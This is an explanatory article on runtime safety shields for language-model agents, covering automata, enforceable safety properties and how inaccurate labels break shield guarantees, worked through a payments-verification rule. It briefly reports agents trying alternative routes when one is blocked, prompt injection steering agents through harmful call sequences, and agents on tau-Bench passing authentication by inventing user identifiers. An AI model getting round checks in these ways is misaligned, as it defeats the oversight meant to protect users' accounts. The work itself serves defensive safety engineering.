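# Runtime safety shields and inaccurate state labels

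## Safety rules, automata and shields

A runtime safety shield is a small program that sits between an AI agent and the tools the agent uses. It checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break a stated safety rule. The method grew out of control engineering and computer security, where engineers wanted a few critical rules to hold in systems too complex to verify as a whole. Since 2025 researchers have applied it to agents built on language models, which can send email, move money and edit files. A shield works from a short list of labels, such as "user verified" or "payee changed", and has no direct access to the inbox or the bank account, so its decisions are sound only if those labels are correct.

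### Agents, labels and traces

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, usually a tool call, and reads the result. A tool call is a structured request to another piece of software. It names a tool and fills in the arguments, for instance a transfer tool with a recipient and an amount. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, a shielding system for agents that have to follow company manuals, write the record of a run as a history

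h = [o₀, α₁, o₁, α₂, o₂, …]

where o₀ is the user's task in plain language, each α is a tool call and each later o is the response to the call before it. Such a history can grow without limit, and much of it is free text, so it is hard to state exact rules about it directly.

A safety rule usually concerns only a few facts. A proposition is a yes-or-no fact that a safety rule mentions, such as "the user is verified". The labelling function turns the raw history into the set of propositions reported as true at each step. It can be a line of code that checks a return value, or a second language model. In the system of Anand and colleagues, for example, a "labeler" model converts the task description and the tools' written replies into formal events. Replacing a detailed history with a short list of propositions is an abstraction, and it deliberately discards nearly everything in the history.

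The remaining sequence, with one set of propositions per step, is called a trace. Every run has two traces. The true trace contains the propositions that actually held at each step, and the observed trace contains those the labelling function returned. In the examples below, the two are identical.

### Safety properties and bad prefixes

A rule defines a set P of allowed traces. P is a safety property if every trace outside P begins with a bad prefix, which is a finite sequence that no continuation can turn into a trace in P. "Never email personal data to an unapproved address" is a safety property because nothing that happens after the email is sent can undo the violation. "Answer every request within five time units" is also a safety property, because the violation is complete once the fifth unit passes without an answer.

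"The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a different sort of rule. After any finite number of steps, the drone could still arrive later, so no bad prefix exists. Computer scientists call this a liveness property. The distinction matters because a program that intervenes during a run can use only what has happened so far. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a mechanism which watches a program's steps and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. If the mechanism rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps, and it must also reject every other run that starts with those steps. The rejected steps therefore form a bad prefix.

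A program cannot enforce every safety property by refusing steps. Schneider's counterexample is the rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a given number of seconds. This is a safety property, but refusing steps does not keep time from passing. If the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, a program can enforce it.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives an example closer to language-model agents, a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. Software could enforce this rule if it could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived. A gate that must allow or refuse each payment immediately cannot enforce it, because an allowed payment cannot be reversed if no confirmation follows, and refusing the payment also blocks runs in which the confirmation would have come.

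### From a rule to an automaton

A shield must stop a run before it completes a bad prefix, so it needs a test fast enough to repeat before every action. A deterministic finite automaton provides such a test. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, and a transition function δ that maps each current state and incoming set of propositions to exactly one next state. The designer creates a state for each situation that differs in what the rule still permits, and sends every bad prefix to a single state called bad. This state is absorbing, meaning every transition from it returns to it. A trace obeys the rule exactly when the automaton never enters bad while reading it.

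Designers often write the rule as a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Software can then translate the formula into an automaton. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses known procedures that check whether such a formula expresses a safety property and, if so, compute its automaton. Some rules need more than a finite set of states. A daily cap on the total paid to each recipient requires a running sum per recipient, so Ray adds counters to the automaton.

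Consider an agent that makes payments for a user. It may pay only if a verification of the user has succeeded since the payee was last changed. The rule needs three labels:

- v: a verification has just succeeded.
- x: the payee has just changed.
- pay: the agent makes a payment.

The automaton needs only two ordinary states, q0 ("not verified") and q1 ("verified"), plus the state bad. The run starts in q0. For simplicity, each step has at most one label, and a step without a label leaves the state unchanged.

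| Current state | after v | after x | after pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (not verified) | q1 | q0 | bad |
| q1 (verified) | q1 | q0 | q1 |
| bad | bad | bad | bad |

The entry for pay in q1 reflects a choice in the rule: one verification covers any number of payments until the payee changes. In temporal logic the same rule reads

(¬pay W v) ∧ G(x → (¬pay W v))

where ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", G is "at every step", and W is "weak until". The expression ¬pay W v means that no payment occurs before a verification, and none at all if no verification ever comes. So the first half covers the start of the run, and the second half imposes the same condition again after each change of payee. Anand and colleagues use the first pattern for a travel agent that must check the distance of a trip before it books a train or a flight.

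Take a run in which the user passes verification, the agent pays, the payee changes, the user passes verification again, and the agent pays the new payee. The automaton goes through

q0 →(v) q1 →(pay) q1 →(x) q0 →(v) q1 →(pay) q1

and never touches bad, so the shield lets both payments through. In a second run the user passes verification, the payee changes, and the agent then proposes a payment:

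q0 →(v) q1 →(x) q0, and pay would lead to bad.

The shield blocks the payment, so the automaton stays in q0. The agent can then request a new verification and try again.

Each event in the second run is ordinary on its own, and a verification did occur, but the order is wrong. A filter that inspected single calls, or only checked whether the user had ever passed verification, would have allowed the payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes most defences shipped with such agents as rule-based checks on individual calls or prompts, while an instruction planted in an email or a web page can steer an agent through a harmful series of calls that each look normal. Some of those defences do record earlier steps, and with enough custom code they could encode the payments rule too. The automaton's advantage is that its record follows mechanically from the stated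 rule.

### Monitors and shields

A monitor and a shield can use the same automaton. A monitor reads the trace and reports a violation when the automaton enters a bad state. It can run alongside the agent or check a log afterwards. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* does the latter, replaying recorded runs from two agent-security benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. For the payments agent, a monitor reports the violation as the money leaves the account, which helps an auditor but does little to protect the account holder.

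Before a proposed action a is taken in the current state q, a shield uses the transition function to compute δ(q, a) and allows the action only if the result is acceptable. In the older literature, Schneider calls his mechanisms "execution monitors", but they prevent violations by terminating the offending program, so they are shields in the sense used here.

For some rules, checking only that the next state is not bad is not enough. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. The inlet valve admits up to 2 litres per second and must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but 6 more litres may flow in before anyone can close it, possibly with none flowing out. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

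*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for finding such limits, which treats the run as a game between the agent and its environment. The method starts with the set of unsafe states and works backwards, adding any state from which the environment can force the run into the set whatever the agent does. It repeats this until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits an action only if the run is certain to stay within that region. This calculation needs a model of what the environment might do.

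In the payments automaton, the search ends immediately. The agent can always decline to pay, so no event outside its control can move the automaton from q0 or q1 into bad, and the one-step check is enough.

A shield that blocked every payment would also keep the automaton out of its bad state, so a shield must do more than prevent violations. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) sets two requirements. Correctness means that the system and shield together satisfy the rules even when the system misbehaves. Minimum interference means that the shield changes the system's choices only when it must, and as little as possible. This second requirement protects useful behaviour that the safety rules don't describe.

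### Acting before or after the agent's choice

A shield can intervene at two points in the agent's loop. Alshiekh and colleagues call the first placement preemptive: before the agent chooses, the shield hands it a list of safe actions. With W now standing for the winning region, the list in state q is

{a : δ(q, a) ∈ W}

so the payments agent in q0 receives every available action except pay, and in q1 it receives all of them. In the second placement, which they call post-posed, the agent chooses freely and the shield inspects the result. If δ(q, a) lies in W, the action goes through unchanged. Otherwise the shield carries out some other action that does keep the run in W. An agent that proposed a payment in q0 might thus find that the shield had started a verification instead.

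Preemptive and post-posed shields can enforce the same rule from the same automaton, and the choice between them is largely practical. Könighofer and colleagues note that a preemptive shield leaves the final decision with the learning algorithm, but the algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-posed shield is easier to attach to an existing agent because it only has to overwrite bad choices. During training, however, it can obscure which action led to a reward, unless the designer credits the reward to the action actually carried out.

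A language model writes a tool call one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so a shield can act either during generation or once the call is complete. Anand and colleagues built both kinds. Their token shield acts during generation, masking the tokens that would spell out an unsafe call and raising the probability of calls that advance the task. This requires access to the model's next-token probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. Their prompt shield works without that access. It checks the complete call, blocks it if it is unsafe, and returns a text explaining which step has to come first.

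*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates* (2026) defines a shield as a table that lists the permitted tool calls for each abstract state. Every list includes HALT, an action that hands control to a human and ends the episode safely, so the agent always has a permitted move. In the experiments with language models, the shield blocks a forbidden call and asks again, but halts on the fourth refusal in a row. A blocked proposal doesn't change the recorded state, just as the payments automaton stays in q0 when the shield stops a payment.

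Anand and colleagues found that an agent may keep proposing blocked calls and never finish its task if the shield only refuses them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that handle transactions. The safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. When the safeguard blocked one unsafe route, the agents tried another. This result comes from a single study and needs replication, but it suggests that a high blocking rate is a poor measure of how well a shielded agent performs.

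### A short history

The idea behind shields predates the term. In 1987 Ramadge and Wonham set out a theory, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, in which a supervisor controls a process, such as a production line, by disabling some of its events. In 1989 they illustrated it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* with a cat and a mouse in a maze of one-way doors. The supervisor opens and closes doors so that the two animals are never in the same room, while leaving them as much freedom as possible. One door always stays open, and the supervisor has to plan around it. This door represents an uncontrollable event, which the supervisor can observe but not prevent.

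The payments agent has the same structure. The shield can stop pay, but it may be unable to control x, for instance if the user edits the payee in a banking app, and it cannot make a verification succeed. It must still be notified of all three events to be in the right state.

In 2000, Schneider introduced automata of this kind to computer security. One of his examples is a two-state automaton that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. He leaves out the forbidden transition rather than drawing one to a bad state, but the effect is the same.

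The term "shield synthesis" dates from 2015, when Bloem and colleagues generated shields automatically for hardware. One of their examples is a traffic-light controller that must never show green to both roads. The shield can't terminate the program, as Schneider's mechanisms do, because the lights must always show something. It corrects a wrong output immediately, without knowing what comes next. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues applied the approach to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and its errors during training can be dangerous, although Könighofer and colleagues date the first work on shielded reinforcement learning to 2018.

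*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing runtime rules for language-model agents. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's opening example, if an agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a verified family member, it must ask the user to confirm. In the paper's tests, such rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and added only milliseconds of delay.

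Work in 2026 has moved towards rules about whole sequences of actions. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces temporal rules on agent "skills", which are bundles of tools with written usage constraints. It builds on Schneider's characterisation of what a monitor can enforce. Anand and colleagues' system uses language models to translate a written manual into temporal logic before it computes the shield. Dantas and colleagues, who searched the literature in May 2026, judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on these agents, but found that its guarantees covered only single steps or short stretches of a run.

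## What a shield guarantees, and on what assumptions

A shield's central guarantee is a theorem about an automaton. It holds whatever the agent proposes, but it covers only the observed trace. Whether the account holder's money is safe also depends on other conditions. An engineer can check some of these, but most designers assume the rest without checking.

### The guarantee and its proof

A shield for a safety property P uses P's automaton and refuses an action a whenever δ(q, a) is bad, where q is the current shield state. If no outside event can lead to bad, as in the payments automaton, then the observed trace of the shielded run contains no bad prefix of P, whatever the agent proposes.

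The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At the start the automaton is in q0, which differs from bad as long as at least one trace obeys the rule. Now assume that the automaton is outside bad after n steps, and consider the next one:

- If an outside event occurs, it cannot lead to bad, by assumption.
- If the shield allows an action, the action has passed the test δ(q, a) ≠ bad.
- If the shield refuses an action, nothing happens and q stays the same.

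So the automaton is still outside bad after n + 1 steps, and by induction it never enters bad. Every trace outside P begins with a bad prefix, so the observed trace obeys the rule.

The proof treats the agent only as a source of proposals, so it holds equally for a careful model, a confused one, or one following instructions planted in an email. That makes the method attractive for language models, since nobody can prove much about their behaviour. But the proof is about q, which the shield computes from reported labels. If the labelling function reports a verification that never took place, the payment goes out even though the proof is still valid.

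### When the environment also moves

When outside events can lead to a violation, as with the hot-water tank, the shield has to keep the run inside the winning region W. In each round of the game that Alshiekh and colleagues define, the environment picks a set of labels l, the system responds with an action a, and the game moves from its current state g to δ(g, l, a). From any state in W, the system has a strategy that avoids unsafe states whatever moves the environment makes.

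It follows that for every state g in W and every l the environment might pick, at least one action leads back into W, and the shield allows exactly the actions that do. The earlier induction now works with "inside W" in place of "outside bad", provided that the run starts in W. The list of allowed actions is never empty, so the shield cannot deadlock. If the shield allowed a step out of W, the environment could force a violation later, and no shield could prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. For any action it forbids, there is an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which allowing the action would carry a non-zero probability of a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

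Their illustration is a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Some simple numbers make the winning region visible. Let the car be d cells from the edge and move v cells per step. At each step it can hold its speed or change it by one, and then it moves. Full braking from speed v covers

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

cells, so the winning region is the set of states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. At speed 4 the car needs 6 cells. With exactly 6 left, the shield has to insist on braking. If the car held its speed instead, it would be 2 cells from the edge at speed 4, and its next move would be 3 cells long even with the brakes on.

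This calculation depends on a model of the road. Suppose that there is ice, and that the brakes may fail on any one step. A failure on the first step is the worst case because it adds v cells to the stopping distance, so at speed 4 the car needs 10 cells instead of 6. A shield designed for a dry road would let the car come within 6 cells of the edge at that speed, and a single brake failure would then send it over.

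Alshiekh and colleagues build this dependence into the game. They combine the automaton for the rule with a second automaton that describes what the environment can do. For their hot-water tank, the combined game has 602 states, including a "paradise state" that the system enters as soon as the environment does something outside the model. The system wins by entering this state. This choice is reasonable because no strategy can guarantee safety if the environment may do anything, but it means the theorem doesn't cover behaviour outside the model. The tank's 93-litre limit, for example, relies on the modelled maximum inflow. If a worn valve admitted 3 litres per second, the tank could take in 9 litres before the valve is allowed to close, and it would overflow without contradicting the proof.

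### The premises

The fact that the automaton stayed out of "bad" shows that nothing the rule was meant to prevent happened only if five assumptions hold. The labels must be correct in the respects that matter to the rule. The model of the environment must cover whatever the environment does. Every relevant action must pass through the shield, the written rule must express what its author meant, and a safe action must be available at every step.

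Every action must pass through the shield. A robot whose motors accept commands from a single channel can meet this requirement, but it is harder to meet for a language-model agent with a web browser or a command line. If the shield checks calls to the transfer tool but the agent can also reach the bank through a script, the shield does not check payments made by the script. The automaton stays in q0, and the guarantee holds for the observed trace because that trace contains no payment.

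Someone who takes over the session after a verification can send all the money in the account to the existing payee without breaking the payments rule. If whoever wrote the rule wanted a fresh verification for each payment, the arrow for pay in q1 should lead back to q0, and enforcing the rule correctly will not fix this. Software can catch some mistakes in rules. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide whether a rule forbids anything at all if the rule language has two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero. The question is decidable for a more restricted language, in which counters only rise and rules compare them only with fixed limits. That language can still express "authenticate before access" and spending caps. However, a rule that forbids the wrong thing will pass this check.

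The need for a safe fallback is easy to overlook with payments, because the shield can simply do nothing. In Ray's model, blocking an action means carrying out a "no-op", an action with no external effect. Deleting the no-ops from a run leaves its sequence of effects unchanged, so a block can never complete a bad prefix and is always safe under the rule. Blocking a rent payment may lead to a costly delay, for example, but it does not break a rule about verification. Ray notes that the model leaves out delays, retries and any change in the agent's behaviour caused by the block.

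For a moving robot, "do nothing" usually means "carry on as before", so a car heading for a cliff would drive off it. Even an emergency stop can be the wrong choice for a machine in the middle of a jump. A power grid that already violates its limits may need several switching steps to recover. A gate that requires a fully safe grid after every action will block each of those steps and leave the grid in violation. *SiLR* (2026), a system for agents that control power grids, is designed to avoid this deadlock. It simulates each proposed action one step ahead and compares the violations on each branch (a connection such as a power line), instead of requiring that all of them vanish at once.

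Theorists often state separately the assumption that a safe fallback action is always available. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a shield sound if every policy that complies with it meets the specification, and realizable if a policy that has complied so far can always continue to comply. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) makes a "no stuck" assumption, which means that a shielded controller never reaches a state where the shield has no safe action to offer.

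### From the observed trace to the true trace

The premise about labels deserves a more exact form, because "the labels are correct" turns out to be more than the argument needs. For an observed trace o, let B(o) be the set of true traces that could lie behind it:

B(o) = {τ : some shielded run has true trace τ and observed trace o}

The shield ensures that o is in P. The true trace is then guaranteed to be in P exactly when

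B(o) ⊆ P for every observed trace o in P that the shielded system can produce.

If every trace in B(o) obeys the rule, then so does the true trace, because it belongs to B(o). Conversely, suppose the condition fails for some o. Then B(o) contains a trace τ that breaks the rule, and by the definition of B(o), some run has exactly the pair of traces τ and o. In that run, the shield works as proved and its log shows no violation, but the rule is broken.

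With perfect labels, B(o) contains only o, so the condition holds trivially. But it can also hold with faulty labels. For example, if a log sometimes records an entry twice in a row, the payments automaton still reaches the same state, whether the repeated entry is a verification, a change of payee or a payment. *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) calls a property immune to a kind of error if such errors cannot affect it, and calls a verdict trustworthy if it is sure to be correct despite them. The paper proves that immunity to a single error of a given kind is equivalent to immunity to any number of them, which makes the check much shorter. The payments rule is not immune to swaps. If the user passes verification and the payee then changes, but the log records these events in the opposite order, the shield is in q1 when it should be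 in q0. Whether a false or missed label does harm also depends on the rule and the automaton's current state.

When the condition fails, a designer can sometimes restore it by enforcing a stricter rule on the observed trace. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) calls such a rule a "sufficient surrogate". Translated to shields, it is a condition C on the observed trace such that every true trace which could have produced an observation satisfying C obeys the original rule. This definition admits useless surrogates, such as a condition that no trace satisfies, which would make the shield block everything. The useful surrogate is the weakest one, which accepts an observed trace o whenever B(o) ⊆ P. Ferguson and colleagues concede that this definition of the weakest surrogate mostly restates the problem. It becomes practical when the weakest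 surrogate can be written as an ordinary temporal formula that existing monitors can run.

They prove that this happens for rules that count events. Suppose an agent may send at most ten messages to people outside the company, and the label "recipient is external" may be wrong on at most two steps of the run. A shield that allows ten messages labelled external could let twelve through. The weakest surrogate is a limit of eight, because eight messages labelled external and two mislabelled ones make ten, while a limit of nine could let eleven through. When all the labels are right, the agent loses two messages that the rule would have allowed. The method also assumes a trustworthy bound on the number of errors, which someone has to establish.

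A second source of evidence can also shrink B(o). In another result by Ferguson and colleagues, one channel may swap two neighbouring events and another may corrupt one event. Neither channel is reliable alone, but if both report the same sequence of distinct events, every event except the last is certain, because a swap changes two positions and a single corruption can account for only one. The last event may have been swapped with one not yet reported. To use this result, the payments agent would keep two independent logs of verifications and payee changes, and wait for one more event before trusting the latest entry.

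### How published theorems word the premise

Papers on shields differ in where they put the assumption about labels. In Alshiekh and colleagues' proof it sits in the notation. The world passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂, … while the agent takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …, and the theorem states that the sequence

(f(s₀), a₀), (f(s₁), a₁), (f(s₂), a₂), …

obeys the specification, where f is the function that assigns labels to states. Here f depends only on the true state, and the same f supplies the labels for both the shield and the specification. A sensor that reports something other than f(s) has no place in the model, so the question of a wrong label cannot come up.

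Ray states the assumption in the theorem itself. Fix a list Π of yes-or-no predicates whose values an oracle, an idealised source that never errs, supplies to the shield. Ray then asks which rules a shield can enforce without ever failing or getting in the way. The shield has to be sound, so that no sequence of proposals leads to a bad prefix among the actions carried out. It also has to be transparent, so that a sequence of proposals that obeys the rule goes through untouched. Ray's Theorem 1 states that a deterministic shield can do both for a rule P, which at least one trace must satisfy, if and only if

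1. P is a safety property, and
2. an automaton of the permitted kind, which may consult Π, recognises the good prefixes of P, meaning the finite sequences that do not already contain a violation.

These conditions are sufficient by the same kind of induction as above. The first is also necessary. Suppose a shield enforces a rule P that is not a safety property. Then some trace x breaks P, although every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of a trace that obeys P. Suppose the agent proposes x one action at a time. At each step, the history so far matches that of a trace that obeys P, and transparency forbids the shield to interfere with that trace. A deterministic shield must make the same decision given the same history and oracle values, so it allows the action. The shield therefore allows all of x, which contradicts soundness. For the second condition, Ray uses the shield itself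 as the recogniser. Ray runs it on a finite sequence and rejects the sequence if the shield refuses any action. This procedure accepts exactly the good prefixes. Letting the shield make random choices or substitute a different action does not extend enforcement beyond safety properties.

Ray's running example shows how much the phrase "relative to fixed oracle predicates" covers. An email and payments assistant has three rules: never send personal data to an unapproved recipient, never exceed a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, and send nothing after the user has revoked access. Software can determine whether a transfer exceeds the cap and whether access has been revoked, given a trusted clock that assigns each transfer to a day. Whether an email "contains personal data" depends on its meaning, so only a fallible judge can decide. Ray handles that case with separate, statistical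 results.

When the judge is fallible, the theorem can also be read as a guarantee about a different rule. If the judge is a fixed program that always returns the same answer for the same history, a shield can perfectly enforce the rule that no email the judge classifies as containing personal data is sent to an unapproved recipient. All the errors come from differences between this rule and the one the user asked for.

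Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, are the most explicit about labels. Their monitor, TRAC, keeps the rule as a formula and rewrites it after each step into a formula for what the rest of the run must satisfy. For the payments rule, with F standing for G(x → (¬pay W v)), this gives

(¬pay W v) ∧ F →(v) F →(x) (¬pay W v) ∧ F →(pay) False

The three formulas correspond to q0, q1 and bad, so the method serves the same purpose as the automaton. Its advantage is that the current formula is readable and can go directly into a prompt to remind the agent of its obligations.

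Theorem 4.1 in Alamdari and colleagues' paper assumes "a perfect labeling function", meaning one that never assigns an incorrect proposition and assigns all the relevant ones. Under that assumption, if TRAC reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can break the rule. The proof takes only a line or two because, once the labels are correct, the result follows from known facts about the rewriting procedure. Alamdari and colleagues point out that traditional monitoring assumed fully observable propositions with clear meanings, whereas a language model's output is free text that needs interpretation. A labelling function, in their broad sense, can be a classifier, a unit test, human feedback or another language model, and few of these are perfect.

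Theorem 4.1 establishes soundness, which means that the monitor's alarms are justified. A shield also needs completeness, which means that every bad prefix triggers the verdict "violated". Rewriting alone does not ensure this. For example, the formula "p holds at every step, and p fails at some step" is impossible to satisfy, but as long as p keeps holding, the rewriting returns the same formula and never reaches False. A designer who wants to use TRAC as a shield has to add a check for such formulas or restrict the rules so that they do not arise. Alamdari and colleagues treat completeness separately. They also provide a version of the monitor that resets after an alarm, partly because labels can be imprecise and the basic version treats a rule as permanently broken after one alarm.

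Some recent work assumes that the designer knows something about the labeling errors, rather than that the labels are perfect. The main theorem of *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), for instance, applies if the true pattern of perception errors lies within a stated set of candidate patterns. This assumption is weaker, but it is still an empirical one that the proof cannot establish.

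### A robot on slippery ground

Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026), in *SafeTap*, present a shield for a four-legged robot that takes orders in plain language. A language model translates an order such as "trot slowly and turn left" into a 17-bit word that encodes the gait, the speed on a scale from 0 to 15, the turning direction and so on. A second word of 20 bits describes the surroundings, with fields for the type of terrain, the slope, nearby obstacles, wind and battery level. The rules are temporal formulas over these fields. They build on a method that Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, developed for rules about data such as numbers, where earlier shields could handle only yes-or-no propositions. One of the rules is

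G(terrain = slippery → speed ≤ 3)

Rodríguez and Sánchez state that the shielded robot's behaviour always satisfies the specification, regardless of the language model's output or disturbances in the environment. Their simulations support this claim. They tested four simulated robots, each in 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps. Without the shield, there were 495 safety violations when a human operator gave the orders and 560 when a language model planned the route by itself. With the shield, there were none in either case. The shield took about a tenth of a millisecond per step and also handled nonsense orders such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo".

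The shield comes from a game in which the environment is an adversary that can turn flat ground into ice from one step to the next. The game has only one terrain value per step, which is both the actual terrain in the safety rule and the reading that the shield receives. The adversary therefore has no move in which the ground is icy and the reading is "flat", so the guarantee covers sudden changes in terrain but assumes that the readings are correct.

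A real robot can easily meet that situation. Suppose it walks onto wet tiles, the camera software classifies them as flat, and the language model outputs a command for speed 12. The shield evaluates the formula using that label and passes the command on. The observed trace satisfies the rule, although the true trace breaks it. The simulation could not expose this problem because its random perturbations change the terrain field directly and do not include misread terrain. Rodríguez and Sánchez list sensor noise and the mismatch between continuous reality and discrete fields among the issues that remain before they can move to hardware. They also write that a small finite model cannot faithfully capture perception uncertainty, among other things, and give this as a reason to synthesise only a shield and leave the rest of the control to other components. The same limitation applies to the shield,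 at least for rules that mention perceived facts.

The condition B(o) ⊆ P shows what a repair would involve. If ice can lie behind any terrain reading, the robot has to keep to speed 3 everywhere, which is safe but makes it of little use outdoors. If tests establish that the camera sometimes reports ice as soft ground but never as flat or rocky, the robot only needs to apply the limit when the camera reports slippery or soft ground. Most of the safety case then depends on those tests.

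There is a similar gap between the robot's commands and its motion. The rule limits the commanded speed, but a heavy robot moving at speed 12 does not slow to 3 within one 20-millisecond control step. To limit how fast the robot actually moves on ice, the rule would have to apply to measured speed and the shield would have to plan ahead, as in the car example.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

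A sceptic might conclude that such theorems are empty if they prove a shield safe only when its labels are right and nobody can tell whether they are. The problem then becomes getting the labels right, which in the worst case is as hard as getting the agent's behaviour right without a shield. For example, an agent that could reliably tell which emails contain personal data might hardly need a shield to stop it sending them.

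Defenders of shields reply that a shield moves the problem to where engineers can check it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that training can make unsafe actions less likely but cannot guarantee that a language model will never break a given requirement, because language models are probabilistic. With a shield, engineers can check things such as whether the identity service returns "success" only after a successful check, instead of whether the model would make an unverified payment in any possible conversation. They can read and test the code behind that return value, and keep using it when the company switches to a new language model. If a forbidden payment does go through, the theorem implies that at least one premise has failed, and a record of the labels and proposed actions gives investigators a short list of places to look.

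This reply is persuasive for the payments rule, but it gets weaker the more labels depend on interpretation. When a second language model decides whether a text contains personal data, engineers are trusting that model instead of the first. This may still help, because the second model answers a narrower question and engineers can measure its errors on examples. But this gives them an error rate, and it would be misleading to call that a guarantee.

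A label that looks like a hard fact can still depend on the agent. Dantas and colleagues report that agents on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, got past authentication checks by inventing user identifiers. Such a check can run exactly as written and return a correct answer about the wrong person. A shield can therefore rely on these labels only if the agent cannot choose or edit the information they come from. Many agents today do not meet this condition, because the language model fills in the arguments of every call, including calls that verify something.

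A conditional guarantee is therefore more useful for some labels than for others, and readers can judge how useful only if the developer says where each label comes from. Ray's proposed minimum standard for reports on runtime guardrails includes the rule language, the facts the shield receives from outside and the metadata it trusts. For the payments agent, this could take three lines: v is what the identity service returns when called with an account number from the login session, which the agent cannot alter; x comes from the bank's own record of payee changes; and pay covers every route by which the agent can move money.

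## How one wrong label moves through the automaton

Suppose the labelling function makes one mistake with the payments rule and gets every other label in the run right. The mistake may have no effect, or it may leave the account open to unverified payments for hundreds of steps. The outcome depends on which label is wrong, the direction of the error and the state of the automaton at the time.

A false label is a proposition that the labelling function reports although it does not hold, and a missed label is one that holds but is not reported. Mistaking one event for another produces both errors. For example, if the labelling function reports a change of payee as a verification, it misses an x and adds a false v. The shield's own errors are missed violations, which are rule-breaking actions that it allows, and false blocks, which are permitted actions that it refuses.

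### Two copies of the automaton

To follow an error, imagine two copies of the payments automaton running side by side. One reads the true trace, and its state is the true state. The other reads the observed trace, and its state is the shield state. Nobody can run the first copy in practice, because nobody has the true trace, but it is easy to run on paper. Until a violation occurs, the pair (true state, shield state) has four possible values:

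- (q0, q0) and (q1, q1): the shield decides correctly.
- (q1, q0): the user is verified, but the shield refuses to let the agent pay.
- (q0, q1): the user is not verified, and the shield will let any payment through.

The last pair is the dangerous one. The table shows what a single error does when the two copies agree beforehand.

| Error | Starting from (q0, q0) | Starting from (q1, q1) |
|---|---|---|
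| false v | (q0, q1), dangerous | no change |
| missed v | (q1, q0), false blocks | no change |
| false x | no change | (q1, q0), false blocks |
| missed x | no change | (q0, q1), dangerous |
| missed pay | (bad, q0), immediate violation | no harm |
| false pay | one false block | no harm |

A false v does its damage when the user has not passed verification. Say the user mistypes a code and the identity service rejects it, but the labelling function misreads the reply:

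(q0, q0) →(false v) (q0, q1) →(pay) (bad, q1)

A missed x does its damage after a genuine verification. Someone edits the payee in the banking app, and the notification never reaches the shield:

(q0, q0) →(v) (q1, q1) →(missed x) (q0, q1) →(pay) (bad, q1)

In both runs the observed trace is a verification followed by a payment, which the rule allows.

Errors in labelling pay have different effects because pay never moves the automaton between q0 and q1. If the labelling function fails to label a call as a payment, perhaps because the agent is buying a gift card, the shield doesn't apply its test for pay and the money leaves the account. In q0 this is an immediate violation, even though the shield state was correct. The opposite error, such as labelling a balance enquiry as a payment, blocks one harmless call in q0 and has no further effect.

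One error can cancel another. In the pair (q0, q1), a false x returns the shield to q0, the correct state. A correctly reported v also takes all four pairs to (q1, q1), and a correct x takes all four to (q0, q0), because each of these labels leads to the same state wherever the automaton was before. An error in v or x therefore lasts at most until the next correct v or x.

Until then, the observed trace contains no sign of a dangerous error. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe a small system in which runs with and without a fault produce the same visible events forever, so an observer can never know that the fault occurred. The payments shield has the same problem in (q0, q1), because the labels that follow a false v could also have followed a real one. There is also no refusal to prompt anyone to check. False blocks are much easier to notice because the agent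 receives a refusal. It can then ask for a new verification, and a correct v brings the pair to (q1, q1).

### Labels that arrive late or in the wrong order

A late label amounts to a missed label at the step where it belonged and a false label at the step where it arrives. The table above therefore covers late labels too.

If the bank's notice of a payee change takes five steps to arrive, the pair is (q0, q1) for those five steps, and the agent can pay the new payee without a verification. The shield returns to q0 when the notice arrives, which ends the danger. If v is five steps late instead, the shield only blocks payments for five steps. But if the payee changes while v is on its way, the two labels arrive in reverse order. The late v then puts the shield wrongly in q1, and the error lasts until the next correct v or x.

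Repeating a label immediately is harmless, but if the network resends an old v after a payee change, the shield ends up in q1, just as it would after a late v.

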